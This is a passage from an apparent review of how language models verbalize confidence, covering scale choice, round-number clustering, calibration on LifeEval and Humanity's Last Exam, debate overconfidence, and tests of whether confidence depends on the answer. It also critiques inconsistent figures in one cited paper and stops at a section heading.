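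Small changes in d' also affect the comparison of scales. When LLaMA-4-Scout switched from 0–100 to 0–20, its meta-d' rose by 2%, from 1.52 to 1.55, while its M-ratio rose by 9%, from 0.76 to 0.83. Most of the rise in M-ratio comes from a lower d', although the model's accuracy hardly changed. In the averages above, 0–10 has a slightly better M-ratio than 0–100 but a worse meta-d'.

Meta-d' on its own is still higher on the 0–20 scale for all seven models, by 0.03 to 0.12. But differences this small can come from the threshold for high confidence. Only ratings above 90% of the scale count as high, such as 95 out of 100. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top value qualifies, while both 19 and 20 qualify on the 0–20 scale. AUROC doesn't need a threshold, but the published tables give it only for the standard scale.

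ECE was lower on the 0–20 scale than on the standard one for every main model, for example 0.05 against 0.08 for GPT-5.2. However, most of this gain disappears in the two cases where Dai and Wang also used bins with equal numbers of replies. With those bins, switching to the 0–20 scale lowers ECE on MMLU from 0.051 to 0.048 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.078 to 0.075 for LLaMA-4-Maverick.

Other studies don't settle whether changing the scale helps. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of summaries agreed better with human experts on a 1–10 scale than on a 1–100 scale, with average rank correlations of 0.428 and 0.383. The 1–100 scale did slightly better for coherence, one of the four qualities rated. The overall advantage of the 1–10 scale nearly vanished when the researchers averaged ten samples per summary, which gave correlations of 0.389 and 0.379. When Merdjanovska and colleagues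 tried a 0–9 scale, confidence reports still clustered and were about as useful as before for deciding which answers to reject.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, reports that on smaller scales, models' replies matched percentages in the prompt much less often, but their errors grew. The models estimated probabilities that follow from given numbers, such as a base rate and the accuracy of a test, so each problem had a known right answer. Part of the increase in error could be rounding, since a scale in steps of ten can't express a probability of 8.33%. The models were also judging probabilities within a problem, and their confidence in their own answers may behave differently.

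A 0–20 scale is reasonable to try, but the evidence that it draws more self-knowledge from a model is weak.

### Raised lower bounds and odd ranges

Dai and Wang also kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60. The prompt still described the lowest value as no confidence at all, so on a scale from 60 to 100, a model that was 50% confident should have reported 80.

Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 20 made little difference, but on a 60–100 scale the reports bunched near the top. The central 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered 12.4 points on the 0–100 scale and about 3 points on the 60–100 scale. If the model had simply rescaled its reports, they would have covered about 5. Its meta-d' fell from 1.84 to 1.38, and the other five models also got worse.

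The threshold for high confidence also complicates this comparison. A report of 95 is above the 90% point on the standard scale but only 87.5% of the way from 60 to 100, so it counts as high confidence on the first scale and low on the second. This can't fully explain the drop in meta-d', because Gemini 3.1 Pro's also fell, from 1.42 to 1.12, even though it mostly reported 100 on the standard scale, which counts as high on both.

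The strongest evidence of a preference for round numbers comes from scales with unusual endpoints. On a scale from 0 to 73, for example, 95% confidence corresponds to about 69. If models rescaled their confidence this way, roughly a fifth of their reports would be multiples of five.

| Range | Multiples of five among available values | Multiples of five among reports | Reports outside the range |
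|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 21% | 89–97% | about 0% |
| 0–97 | 20% | 85–94% | 0.4–1.2% |
| 0–73 | 20% | 71–83% | 1.8–5.8% |
| 7–79 | 19% | 70–81% | 2.1–6.1% |
| 14–86 | 21% | 69–80% | 2.4–6.5% |
| 3–38 | 19% | 58–68% | 8.6–21.2% |

The share of round numbers fell on every odd range, so the models did adjust. But even between 3 and 38, multiples of five were about three times as common as they would be if reports were spread evenly. Qwen3-30B had the strongest preference for them on that range and also left the range most often, in 21.2% of its replies. The out-of-range rates are slightly too low because the researchers ignored reports that missed the range by 5% of its width or less. For example, a report of 100 on the 0–97 scale would not have counted as out of range.

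M-ratios were lower on the 0–97 scale than on the standard scale, which Dai and Wang take as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor. That explanation doesn't fit the results well, because GPT-5.2 and the two LLaMA-4 models mostly reported 95 or 90, which were still available, yet their M-ratios fell by 0.02, the same amount as Gemini's.

The 3–38 range also tests whether spreading reports out makes them more informative. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) lists the ability to use diverse scores from the full range as one requirement for reliable reports. Dai and Wang note that models with more concentrated reports tend to have lower M-ratios, though the association is loose across the six models. On the 3–38 range, the entropy of GPT-5.2's reports rose from 1.42 to 1.76 bits while its meta-d' fell from 1.84 to 1.45. Entropy also rose and meta-d' fell in the other five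 models. Forcing a model away from the numbers it usually reports can therefore make its reports more varied but less informative.

### Inconsistencies in the published figures

In Dai and Wang's tables, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average AUROC of 0.79 is inconsistent with its other figures. Out of every 100 TruthfulQA questions, Gemini got 70 right and 30 wrong. It reported a confidence of 100 on about 70 of them, and 75% of those answers were right, which makes about 52 right and 17 wrong. Each of those 17 wrong answers ties with the 52 right ones and outranks the other 18 right answers. Even if the remaining 13 wrong answers ranked below every right one, the AUROC would be only 0.64. The maximum is even lower on MMLU and GSM8K.

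Qwen3-30B, whose most common report is also 100, has the same problem. Its published average AUROC is 0.74, but its AUROC can't exceed about 0.71 on any of the three datasets. Until someone explains this discrepancy, neither published AUROC is good evidence that the model's reports separate right answers from wrong ones.

The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. Qwen3-30B scored 72%, 62% and 58% on the three datasets, which averages to 64%, but the summary table lists 68%. For the other models the discrepancy is two or three points.

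Other figures vary less than separate measurements with this much sampling noise normally would. In all six models, accuracy at the most commonly reported confidence level drops by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K and by exactly four more on TruthfulQA, although overall accuracy drops by varying amounts. The M-ratio also falls by exactly 0.02 in all six models when the top of the scale moves from 100 to 97. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the 0–20 scale's advantage is 0.03 at each of three temperatures and under each of two prompt changes, one of which reverses the meaning of the endpoints.

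There may be an innocent explanation, such as rounding or a mistake in assembling the tables. The project page has the paper, its source files and its figures, but doesn't mention the raw replies needed to check. Other groups found the clustering independently, but the ranking of scales depends mostly on these numbers and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on differences of a few hundredths.

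### Frequent tokens or human rounding

Dai and Wang think models favour round numbers because these occur often in their training text. On this view, a model assigns a high probability to "95" partly because the token is common, regardless of how likely the model's answer is to be right.

A second possibility is that models have learned how people express confidence. People round, and someone who says they are 95% sure rarely means 95 rather than 94. A model that follows this convention could have a finer internal estimate and round it to a customary value. Its report would lose some precision but still depend on the estimate, whereas a pull towards common tokens could produce a 95 without any estimate.

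To support the token explanation, Dai and Wang looked at the token probabilities behind the confidence reports of LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B on MMLU. Among the most probable tokens on the 0–100 scale, multiples of five held 92.4% of the probability for LLaMA and 94.1% for Qwen. On the 0–20 scale, they held 67.3% and 69.8%. These shares correlated with how often the models reported multiples of five, at 0.93 and 0.91.

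This correlation is weak evidence about the cause. At temperature 0 a model emits its most probable token, so the probabilities and the reports almost inevitably agree. The drop on the 0–20 scale is also ambiguous. On that scale, 85, 90 and 95 become 17, 18 and 19, none of which is a multiple of five, so a model that merely converted its most common reports would also show a drop.

The Qwen figure also has a technical problem. Merdjanovska and colleagues note that the models they tested, which include Qwen3-32B, write each digit as a separate token. If Qwen3-235B does the same, it produces a 9 before the 5, and the first token can't show whether the number will be a multiple of five. Dai and Wang describe the probabilities at a single step but don't explain how they handled numbers that take two steps.

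The temperature check is more useful, though it only tests whether the clustering comes from sampling at temperature 0. A model at temperature 0 always takes the top option, so it could turn a slight preference for 95 into a long run of 95s. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so a slight preference would produce widely scattered reports. GPT-5.2's share of multiples of five fell only from 94.2% to 88.1%, and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 88.7% to 81.4%. The preference is therefore strong in the probabilities themselves, as it would be under either explanation.

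Dai and Wang did not count how often each number occurs in the training text. Even a count might not decide between the two explanations, because they overlap. In 1992 the psychologists Stanislas Dehaene and Jacques Mehler found that round numbers are unusually frequent in several languages, and one reason is that people round. Jhang treats number frequency, rounding conventions and the way models split numbers into tokens as separate reasons to study scales, and warns against inferring a psychological process from matching numbers alone.

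The overall frequency of number tokens in the training text probably doesn't explain the clustering by itself, because that frequency is fixed while the numbers models favour vary with the task. Models favoured 65 for essays, 90 and 95 for summaries, and 90, 95 or 100 for their own answers, although these results come from different models, so the comparison is rough. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) tests this more directly by prompting five models for random numbers within a scoring range. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest scores, Gemma favoured both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral favoured scores near 1. Adding a description of the scoring task to the prompt changed these preferences considerably.

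The token explanation is more plausible if it refers to how often "95" follows a phrase like "my confidence is", rather than how often it appears overall. But this version is hard to distinguish from a learned convention.

Round numbers in the prompt also affect models' answers. *CBEval* asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between two stocks and varied a percentage loss in the prompt from 0 to 100. The probabilities spiked at multiples of ten, although the model's preference should have declined smoothly as the loss grew. A tendency to write common tokens can't explain this result on its own, because the round number was in the prompt.

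There is little evidence comparing models with people. Dai and Wang cite research in which people's ratings work best with five to seven categories, and attribute the higher optimum of 21 in their models to token frequencies. This compares optimal scale lengths rather than rounding, and the doubts about their M-ratios apply here too. Stureborg and colleagues compare the models' habit to the round-number bias in human judgements, and say it is an open question how models would inherit this bias from human writing. Neither group collected confidence reports from people on a 0–100 scale, so it isn't known whether models round more than people do on the same questions.

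An experiment could separate the explanations better than more correlational data. Researchers could fine-tune a model on text in which people state their confidence in unusual numbers, such as 93 or 87, while keeping 90 and 95 as common in other contexts. If the model's reports moved to the unusual numbers, that would favour the explanation that the model learned a convention for stating confidence over the explanation that it reports the numbers that are most common overall.

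## How high, low or middling the reported levels are

The few confidence values a model reports most often matter mostly because of where they lie on the scale. If a model reports the same number after every answer, its calibration error depends as much on the questions as on the number.

| Fixed report | 95% of answers correct | 50% correct | 10% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 points too low | 40 too high | 80 too high |
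| 50 | 45 too low | exact | 40 too high |
| 10 | 85 too low | 40 too low | exact |

A model that always reports 50 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever its accuracy, because right and wrong answers are equally far from 0.5. Always reporting 90 does better than that if more than 70% of the answers are right, and always reporting 10 does better if fewer than 30% are. A fixed 90 therefore hurts a model's score much more on a hard test than on mostly easy questions.

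### One level on easy and hard questions

Real models come close to this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. The models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% of the answers right, but these averages combine cases of overconfidence and underconfidence. The table gives average stated confidence and accuracy for two of the models on four of the sets.

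| Question set | Llama-3.1-70B stated | Llama-3.1-70B correct | o3 stated | o3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 95% | 95% | 83% | 98% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 86% | 92% | 76% | 98% |
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 91% | 79% | 83% | 86% |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 90% | 38% | 82% | 97% |

Llama's average confidence stayed within ten points of 90% on all four question sets. It was slightly below Llama's accuracy on reading comprehension and 51 points above it on the logic puzzles. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 67% on both of those sets, but it got 88% of the reading questions and 29% of the logic puzzles right. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was underconfident on all four sets. The logic figures cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers dropped any question for which at least one model gave no usable reply.

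Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. If confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even without vanity or any other motive. The way researchers measure difficulty can also exaggerate the effect. When they call a set of questions hard because the models did badly on it, unlucky answers make both the set look harder and the models look more overconfident.

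### LifeEval, where the right level is known

To avoid that trap, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty doesn't depend on how the models perform. The prompt gives a person's sex and the age they have already reached, for example an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US mortality tables then supply the real probability for that guess:

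P(death within r years of guess k) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and Sᵢ is the chance of reaching age i, given sex and current age. The researchers can therefore compare each stated probability with a true one, rather than with a single right or wrong outcome.

For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. For the twenty-year range, it averaged 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%. Stated confidence therefore rose by only 46 points between the two ranges, when it should have risen by 82. Most of the error was in the confidence rather than the guesses. The best possible guesses would have had a 56.8% chance of success on average, and all but one of the models reached at least 53%.

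| Model | True probability | Stated probability | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 72% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | 50% | 0.33 |
| o3 | 54% | 54% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 57% | 0.05 |

The slope is how many points overconfidence rises for each point of added difficulty. A model that reported the same confidence on every question would have a slope of about 1, as Claude Haiku 3 does. GPT-4o's average confidence is only 5 points too high, but its slope of 0.60 means that the gap is small partly because overconfidence on harder questions and underconfidence on easier ones cancel out.

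The five reasoning models did much better, with an average slope of 0.17 against 0.73 for the six chat models. Some of them may have memorized the mortality tables. An automated judge found strong signs of specific table values in 72% of DeepSeek-R1's replies and 50% of o3's. But it found them in fewer than 1% of the replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose slopes were still low, at 0.18 and 0.33, so memorization probably doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' better results.

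Some models also favored round numbers less on LifeEval. Only 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports were multiples of five, about what an even spread over whole percentages would give. When the same model judged whether supplied answers were correct, all of its reports were multiples of five. Perhaps it calculated its confidence on LifeEval but used familiar round values when judging answers.

### Frontier models in 2026

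Recent figures for leading models come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which has updates up to September 2026. The exam has 2,500 very hard academic questions, and the model states its confidence with each answer. Scale's calibration error is a root mean square, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does. The last column below, calculated from Scale's figures, is accuracy plus calibration error. This sum is the fixed confidence that would produce the same error, and roughly the highest average confidence the model can have stated.

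| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent fixed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 | 89 |

GPT-5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick date from 2025, and the others from 2026. Calibration error is much lower at the top of the table than at the bottom, largely because the models at the top get more questions right. The last column shows no comparable decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is close to what it would get by reporting 100 every time, and Maverick's matches what it would get by always reporting 89. In Dai and Wang's experiments, which used much easier questions, Gemini most often reported 100 and Maverick 90. Both sets of results are consistent with these models barely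 adjusting their reported confidence to the difficulty of the questions.

The same caution applies to comparisons over time. When the exam came out in early 2025, models typically had accuracy below 10% and errors above 80. By August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, an earlier version of the leaderboard, had 25% accuracy and an error of 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro has nearly the same error but is 21 points more accurate, so its confidence must also be higher.

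Another model on the 2026 list has 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of only 20, so high error is not inevitable at this level of accuracy. The model may recognise many of its mistakes, or it may report about 66% confidence most of the time, which would give the same error. Scale Labs publishes no measure of discrimination that would distinguish between these explanations. It also gives no calibration error for Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest models on the list.

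Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini*, noticed that these two models had much lower errors on the exam than their predecessors. For o3, this may be at least partly because it reports lower confidence. That would reduce its errors on a test where most answers are wrong, but increase them on the reading questions above, where o3 stated 76% and got 98% right.

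The exam probably overstates how overconfident models are in ordinary use. A question qualified only if several leading models of the time failed it, which favours questions that models get confidently wrong. Some of the official answers are also wrong. In 2025, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, so it looks overconfident.

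### High reports that still carry information

Some real models resemble the imaginary model D, whose reports of 99 and 95 were inflated but still informative. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five older models on generated yes/no questions that were unlikely to have appeared in their training data. All five overestimated their accuracy, o1 by about 20 points and GPT-3.5 by about 60. The models reported similar average confidence despite differing in accuracy.

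Within each model, though, lower confidence went with much lower accuracy. When GPT-4o and o1 were fully confident, they were right roughly 80% to 86% of the time. Accuracy fell by about 25 points for every 10-point drop in confidence. If that relation is linear, answers given with 90% confidence were right only 55% to 61% of the time. Sun and colleagues interpret the steep slope as a sign that models are worst at recognising the limits of their knowledge when they are least certain. That describes the bias fairly, but the steep slope also makes the reports more useful after recalibration.

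People in the same study used the scale differently. They got 66% of the answers right and reported 70% confidence on average. Their most common report was 50%, which they gave for nearly 35% of answers. They were right 54% of the time when they reported 50%, so these middle reports were mostly warranted.

Seeing a model's inflated confidence also made people more overconfident. When participants saw a model's answer and could revise their own, their overconfidence rose by 4.2 percentage points. When they also saw the model's confidence, their overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, without a significant further gain in accuracy.

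### Debates that both sides expect to win

A debate between two models constrains confidence differently, because only one side can win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, both models privately stated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

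The models' reported confidence averaged 72.9% before they saw any opposing argument and 83.3% after the closing speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or more.

Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong. Neither model had seen the other's latest speech, so in a single debate both could reasonably think they were ahead. But each debate has one winner and one loser, so well-calibrated debaters' stated chances of winning must average 50% over many debates, however unequal the opponents are. By that standard, the opening reports averaged 23 points too high and the closing reports 33.

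The researchers then had models debate copies of themselves. When the models were told only that the opponent was equally capable, their confidence in winning started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. When they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%.

The prompt encouraged models to think of the number as a dollar bet, which is a weakness of the design because a sensible bet need not equal a probability. At even odds, someone with a 60% chance of winning who wants to maximise expected winnings would bet everything. Still, the models probably treated the number mostly as a probability, since o3-mini opened with exactly 50 every time after the prompt gave it even odds.

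College debaters in an earlier study put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, which made them almost as overconfident as the models. Their estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' opening estimates.

### Near the floor

Models rarely report very low confidence in their own answers, and in some question formats they shouldn't. A model that is less than 50% confident in a true/false answer should choose the other answer. If a model divides 100% among five options, its top choice must get at least 20%. Open-ended questions have no such minimum, and neither does LifeEval, where an average confidence near 10% would have been right for the one-year range.

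Researchers can also make low confidence look rarer than it is by excluding some replies. Michael and colleagues dropped a few replies that gave zero to every option and 54 that hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure".

Low reports can be as badly calibrated as high ones. In debates against its own copy, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average opening confidence in winning was 43%, and 35% when both sides could see the bets. The setup was symmetrical, so each copy had an even chance and these averages were 7 and 15 points too low. The reports also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 26 points, although nothing in the setup justified such large differences before the first exchange.

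### Hedging and the middle of the scale

A model that reports 50 may be honest or evasive, and ECE doesn't distinguish between the two. If half of the events happen, a constant 50 gets a perfect score, just as model A's constant 70 did.

Suppose half of the events have a true chance of 90% and half have a true chance of 10%. A forecaster who always reports 50% has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. One who reports 60% for the likely events and 40% for the unlikely ones has a much worse ECE of 0.3 but a better Brier score of 0.18, because the forecasts have a resolution of 0.16 instead of 0. Both forecasters hedge, but the second can tell which events are likely, so stretching those forecasts to 90% and 10% would lower the Brier score to 0.09.

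A forecaster can have zero resolution without having a habit of hedging. If every event is a coin toss, 50% is the best possible forecast and no one can achieve any resolution. To attribute zero resolution to hedging, a researcher also needs evidence that the events differed in a way the model could have detected.

In the debates with stated odds, a middling confidence level was correct. The ten models together averaged exactly 50.0%, but this was partly luck. Only three of them averaged within half a percentage point of 50%, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 57% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%.

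In LifeEval, a forecasting task where the true chances vary, the average reports were too low when the true chance was high and too high when it was low. This is only weak evidence of hedging towards 50, because the models that adjusted least to difficulty were pulled towards their own usual levels, which were often well above 50 (about 80 for Claude Haiku 3). All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for forecasts by current models.

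LifeEval can also distinguish models that consistently report middling confidence from models whose high and low reports average out to a middling level. Llama-3.1-8B stated 60% on average and o3 stated 54%, so both look cautious. Llama's slope was 0.94, which means it reported about the same confidence whether the task was easy or nearly impossible. o3's slope was 0.19, and its moderate average came from low reports on hard questions and high reports on easy ones.

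## Reports that barely change with the answer, the reasoning or the difficulty

A model's confidence reports can be well calibrated even if they don't depend on its answers. The imaginary model C, which reported either 90 or 50, had an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.738. It could get these scores just by judging how hard each question looks, but then it would give "Sydney" the same confidence as "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. Measures that use one answer per question can't detect this, so researchers swap the answer and check whether the confidence changes.

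### The substitution test

1. Collect several different answers to one question, for example by sampling the model repeatedly.
2. Put the first answer in the prompt and record the probability the model gives to each value on the confidence scale.
3. Replace it with the second answer, leave everything else as it was, and record the probabilities again.
4. Measure how far apart the two distributions are, then repeat with other pairs of answers and other questions.

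The test compares distributions because a single report can hide a change. A model may print 95 both times even though 95 has become much less probable. The distance is usually the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD = ½ Σ P(c) × ln[P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) × ln[Q(c)/M(c)]

P(c) and Q(c) are the probabilities of the confidence value c after the first and second answers, and M(c) is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, if they have no values in common.

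Suppose a model uses only two values, 95 and 60. After "Canberra" it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after "Sydney" 0.6 and 0.4. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so the two halves of the formula are:

- ½ × [0.9 × ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25)] = 0.036
- ½ × [0.6 × ln(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25)] = 0.027

The divergence is 0.063. The studies below count reports as nearly unchanged when the divergence is at most 0.1, so this pair would meet that definition even though the average report fell from 91.5 to 81. The probability of reporting 95 would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.5 for the divergence to exceed 0.1.

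JSD also ignores how far apart the values are and which answer got the higher confidence. A model that switched from always reporting 95 to always reporting 94 would have the maximum JSD of 0.693.

### Answer-independence in text models

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) applied the test to Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and called the failure answer-independence. For trivia questions, they sampled up to 30 answers from the model and removed duplicates. For multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and logic, they used the four options. Most divergences were close to zero, with a long tail of pairs that showed larger changes. The distributions still differed little in a stricter version that paired a correct answer with a wrong one sampled for the same question.

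They also replaced the answer with meaningless padding of the same length. Llama still reported high confidence on trivia questions, as did Mistral-7B on logic questions.

The third piece of evidence is from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to produce the next one. When reporting its confidence, the model attended less to the answer than to the question. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences an output, so the substitution and padding results are more convincing.

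### When equal confidence is a fault

A model can be right to report equal confidence in two answers. If it has no idea who won an obscure election, two guesses may each have a 5% chance of being right, and it should report 5 for both. It should report near 0 for two answers it recognises as wrong, and the same number for two wordings of the same answer. Many pairs in Seo and colleagues' main comparison may have been like this, because the researchers chose answers that differed in content, regardless of correctness. A small divergence is a fault only if the answers differ in their chance of being right, so the comparison of correct and wrong answers is better evidence.

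If the reports are high, the fault is visible even without knowing the correct answer, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers can't add up to more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that reports 90% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980, and also 90% that he was born in 1990. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes the same contradiction in a model that answers a question twice, with 100% confidence in one answer and 95% in a different one.

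Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute such reports to suggestibility: an uncertain model accepts a claim simply because it is in the prompt. A suggestible model and a model that ignores the answer would both give 90% to each birth year. For the models it covers, the padding result favours the explanation that they ignore the answer, since padding contains no claim to accept. Reports may also depend on who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests this by moving the same answer between the model's message and the user's.

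Seo and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which concerns only the question, from confidence, which concerns the question and a particular answer. A report that reflects only uncertainty can help someone decide which questions to pass to a human expert, but not which of two answers to the same question to choose.

### Training on pairs of right and wrong answers

ADVICE is also the name of Seo and colleagues' remedy, a short course of fine-tuning. They started with 4,000 trivia questions, kept those the model answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This left about 1,000 pairs for Gemma and Llama and 2,000 for Mistral. The training minimises the sum of four terms:

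- the usual next-token loss on the correct answer, which preserves the model's other abilities
- max(0, 0.6 − JSD), which penalises similar confidence distributions for the two answers
- max(0, 1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)), which rewards higher confidence in the correct answer
- |1 − (μ₁ + μ₂)|, which pushes the two average confidences to add up to 1

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average confidence, from 0 to 1, in the correct answer and the wrong answer. The last term suits a pair that contains the correct answer, but the probabilities of two candidates out of many need not add up to 1.

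The table shows results before and after training. The first three question sets come from the substitution test, and the last contains easy science questions.

| Question set | Gemma ECE | Gemma AUROC | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.219 → 0.062 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.169 → 0.104 | 0.56 → 0.77 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.210 → 0.056 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.269 → 0.086 | 0.51 → 0.69 |
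| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.391 → 0.119 | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.538 → 0.230 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.049 → 0.142 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.037 → 0.079 | 0.52 → 0.73 |

Before training, the confidence reports barely separated right answers from wrong ones on any set. After training, they separated them fairly well on trivia and less well on logic. On the science questions, discrimination improved but calibration got worse. Both models answer over 90% of these questions correctly, so the high confidence they reported before training was already close to their accuracy.

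Seo and colleagues conclude that answer-independence is the primary cause of overconfidence. Part of their evidence is that the trained models' confidence fell when padding replaced the answer. But the training rewards higher confidence in correct answers, so it should improve discrimination whatever caused the overconfidence.

Training Gemma with only the first two terms, which don't specify which answer should get more confidence, gave a more informative result. Its Brier score on trivia fell from 0.253 to 0.167. Gemma gets about 71% of these questions right, and at that accuracy, reporting the same confidence every time can't score better than about 0.206. So the model mostly moved its confidence in the right direction even though neither term specified that direction, which suggests that it already had some information about which answers were correct.

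The comparison with ConfTuner weakens the causal claim. ConfTuner trains confidence to match correctness without contrasting two answers to the same question, yet it gave Gemma and Mistral a higher AUROC than ADVICE did on trivia, knowledge and logic. Seo and colleagues write that ADVICE did better in 19 of 24 comparisons on the knowledge and logic questions, but by their published averages it did better in 16. Instructing the models to consider their own answer hardly helped, raising Gemma's AUROC on trivia from 0.53 to 0.54.

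### Replacing parts of the reasoning

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, extended the test to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models describe the image, reason towards an answer, and then state their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers replaced one of these parts at a time on four sets of mathematical problems. They compared Qwen3-VL-4B with a version trained with the VL-Calibration method. The table shows how often the divergence was 0.1 or less.

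| Replaced part | Base model | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The answer row is the most worrying because the reasoning was unchanged and led to a different answer from the one the model was judging. A careful reader who saw that mismatch would usually lose confidence.

The other two rows are harder to interpret because two sound ways of reaching the same answer may well deserve the same confidence. Yang and colleagues asked another model to write alternative descriptions and reasoning that kept the final answer, and the descriptions also had to match the image.

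The increase after VL-Calibration may also be partly an artefact. The trained model reports separate scores for its vision and its reasoning, and the researchers averaged the two divergences. If a swap changes one score by a divergence of 0.15 and leaves the other unchanged, the average is 0.075 and the case counts as nearly unchanged. In the larger 8B model, the share for image descriptions rose only from 64–73% to 70–79%. Yang and colleagues report that training with the other methods they tested, including ConfTuner, reduced the independence but did not remove it. These results therefore don't support a general claim that calibration training makes models less sensitive to their answers.

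VL-Calibration also raised the smaller model's average AUROC across ten benchmarks from 0.54 to 0.76, so its reports became much more informative even though they changed less when the answer changed. This could happen if the model learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, much as model C might. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that a model could achieve a low ECE by learning its usual accuracy at each level of difficulty.

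A test of whether confidence moves in the right direction used about 18,000 sets of matched pairs. One version in each pair was sound, and the other had a single error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the base models gave the sound version only 0.059 more confidence at 4B and 0.084 more at 8B. After VL-Calibration, the gaps were 0.053 and 0.065.

These gaps are small, but they are averages over the three kinds of error. The faults in the reasoning left the correct final answer unchanged, so confidence in that answer needn't fall much. Some errors were also hard to spot. A different model shown both versions side by side picked out the faulty one in 72% to 76% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

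### Hiding the reasoning

Yang and colleagues also prevented the models from attending to some or all of their reasoning when reporting confidence. Confidence fell slightly as the hidden share rose to 75%, then rose again when all of it was hidden. Hiding the reasoning lowered average confidence by 0.043 and 0.079 in the base models, and raised it by 0.012 and 0.018 in the VL-Calibration models.

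They treat a score near zero as a sign that the model doesn't use its reasoning, which is doubtful because good reasoning should raise confidence and bad reasoning should lower it, so the changes can cancel out. If reports were perfectly calibrated both with and without the reasoning, both sets of reports would average to the model's accuracy and the score would be exactly zero, however closely the model followed its reasoning. The score of −0.012 is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

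Their third experiment used the models' own expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5% of the base model's reasoning texts and 57.2% of the trained 4B model's. The researchers measured confidence just before each expression and again at the end of the sentence. Confidence changed by 0.02 or less in 78.5% of cases for the base model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it showed no general tendency to fall.

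### Insensitivity to difficulty

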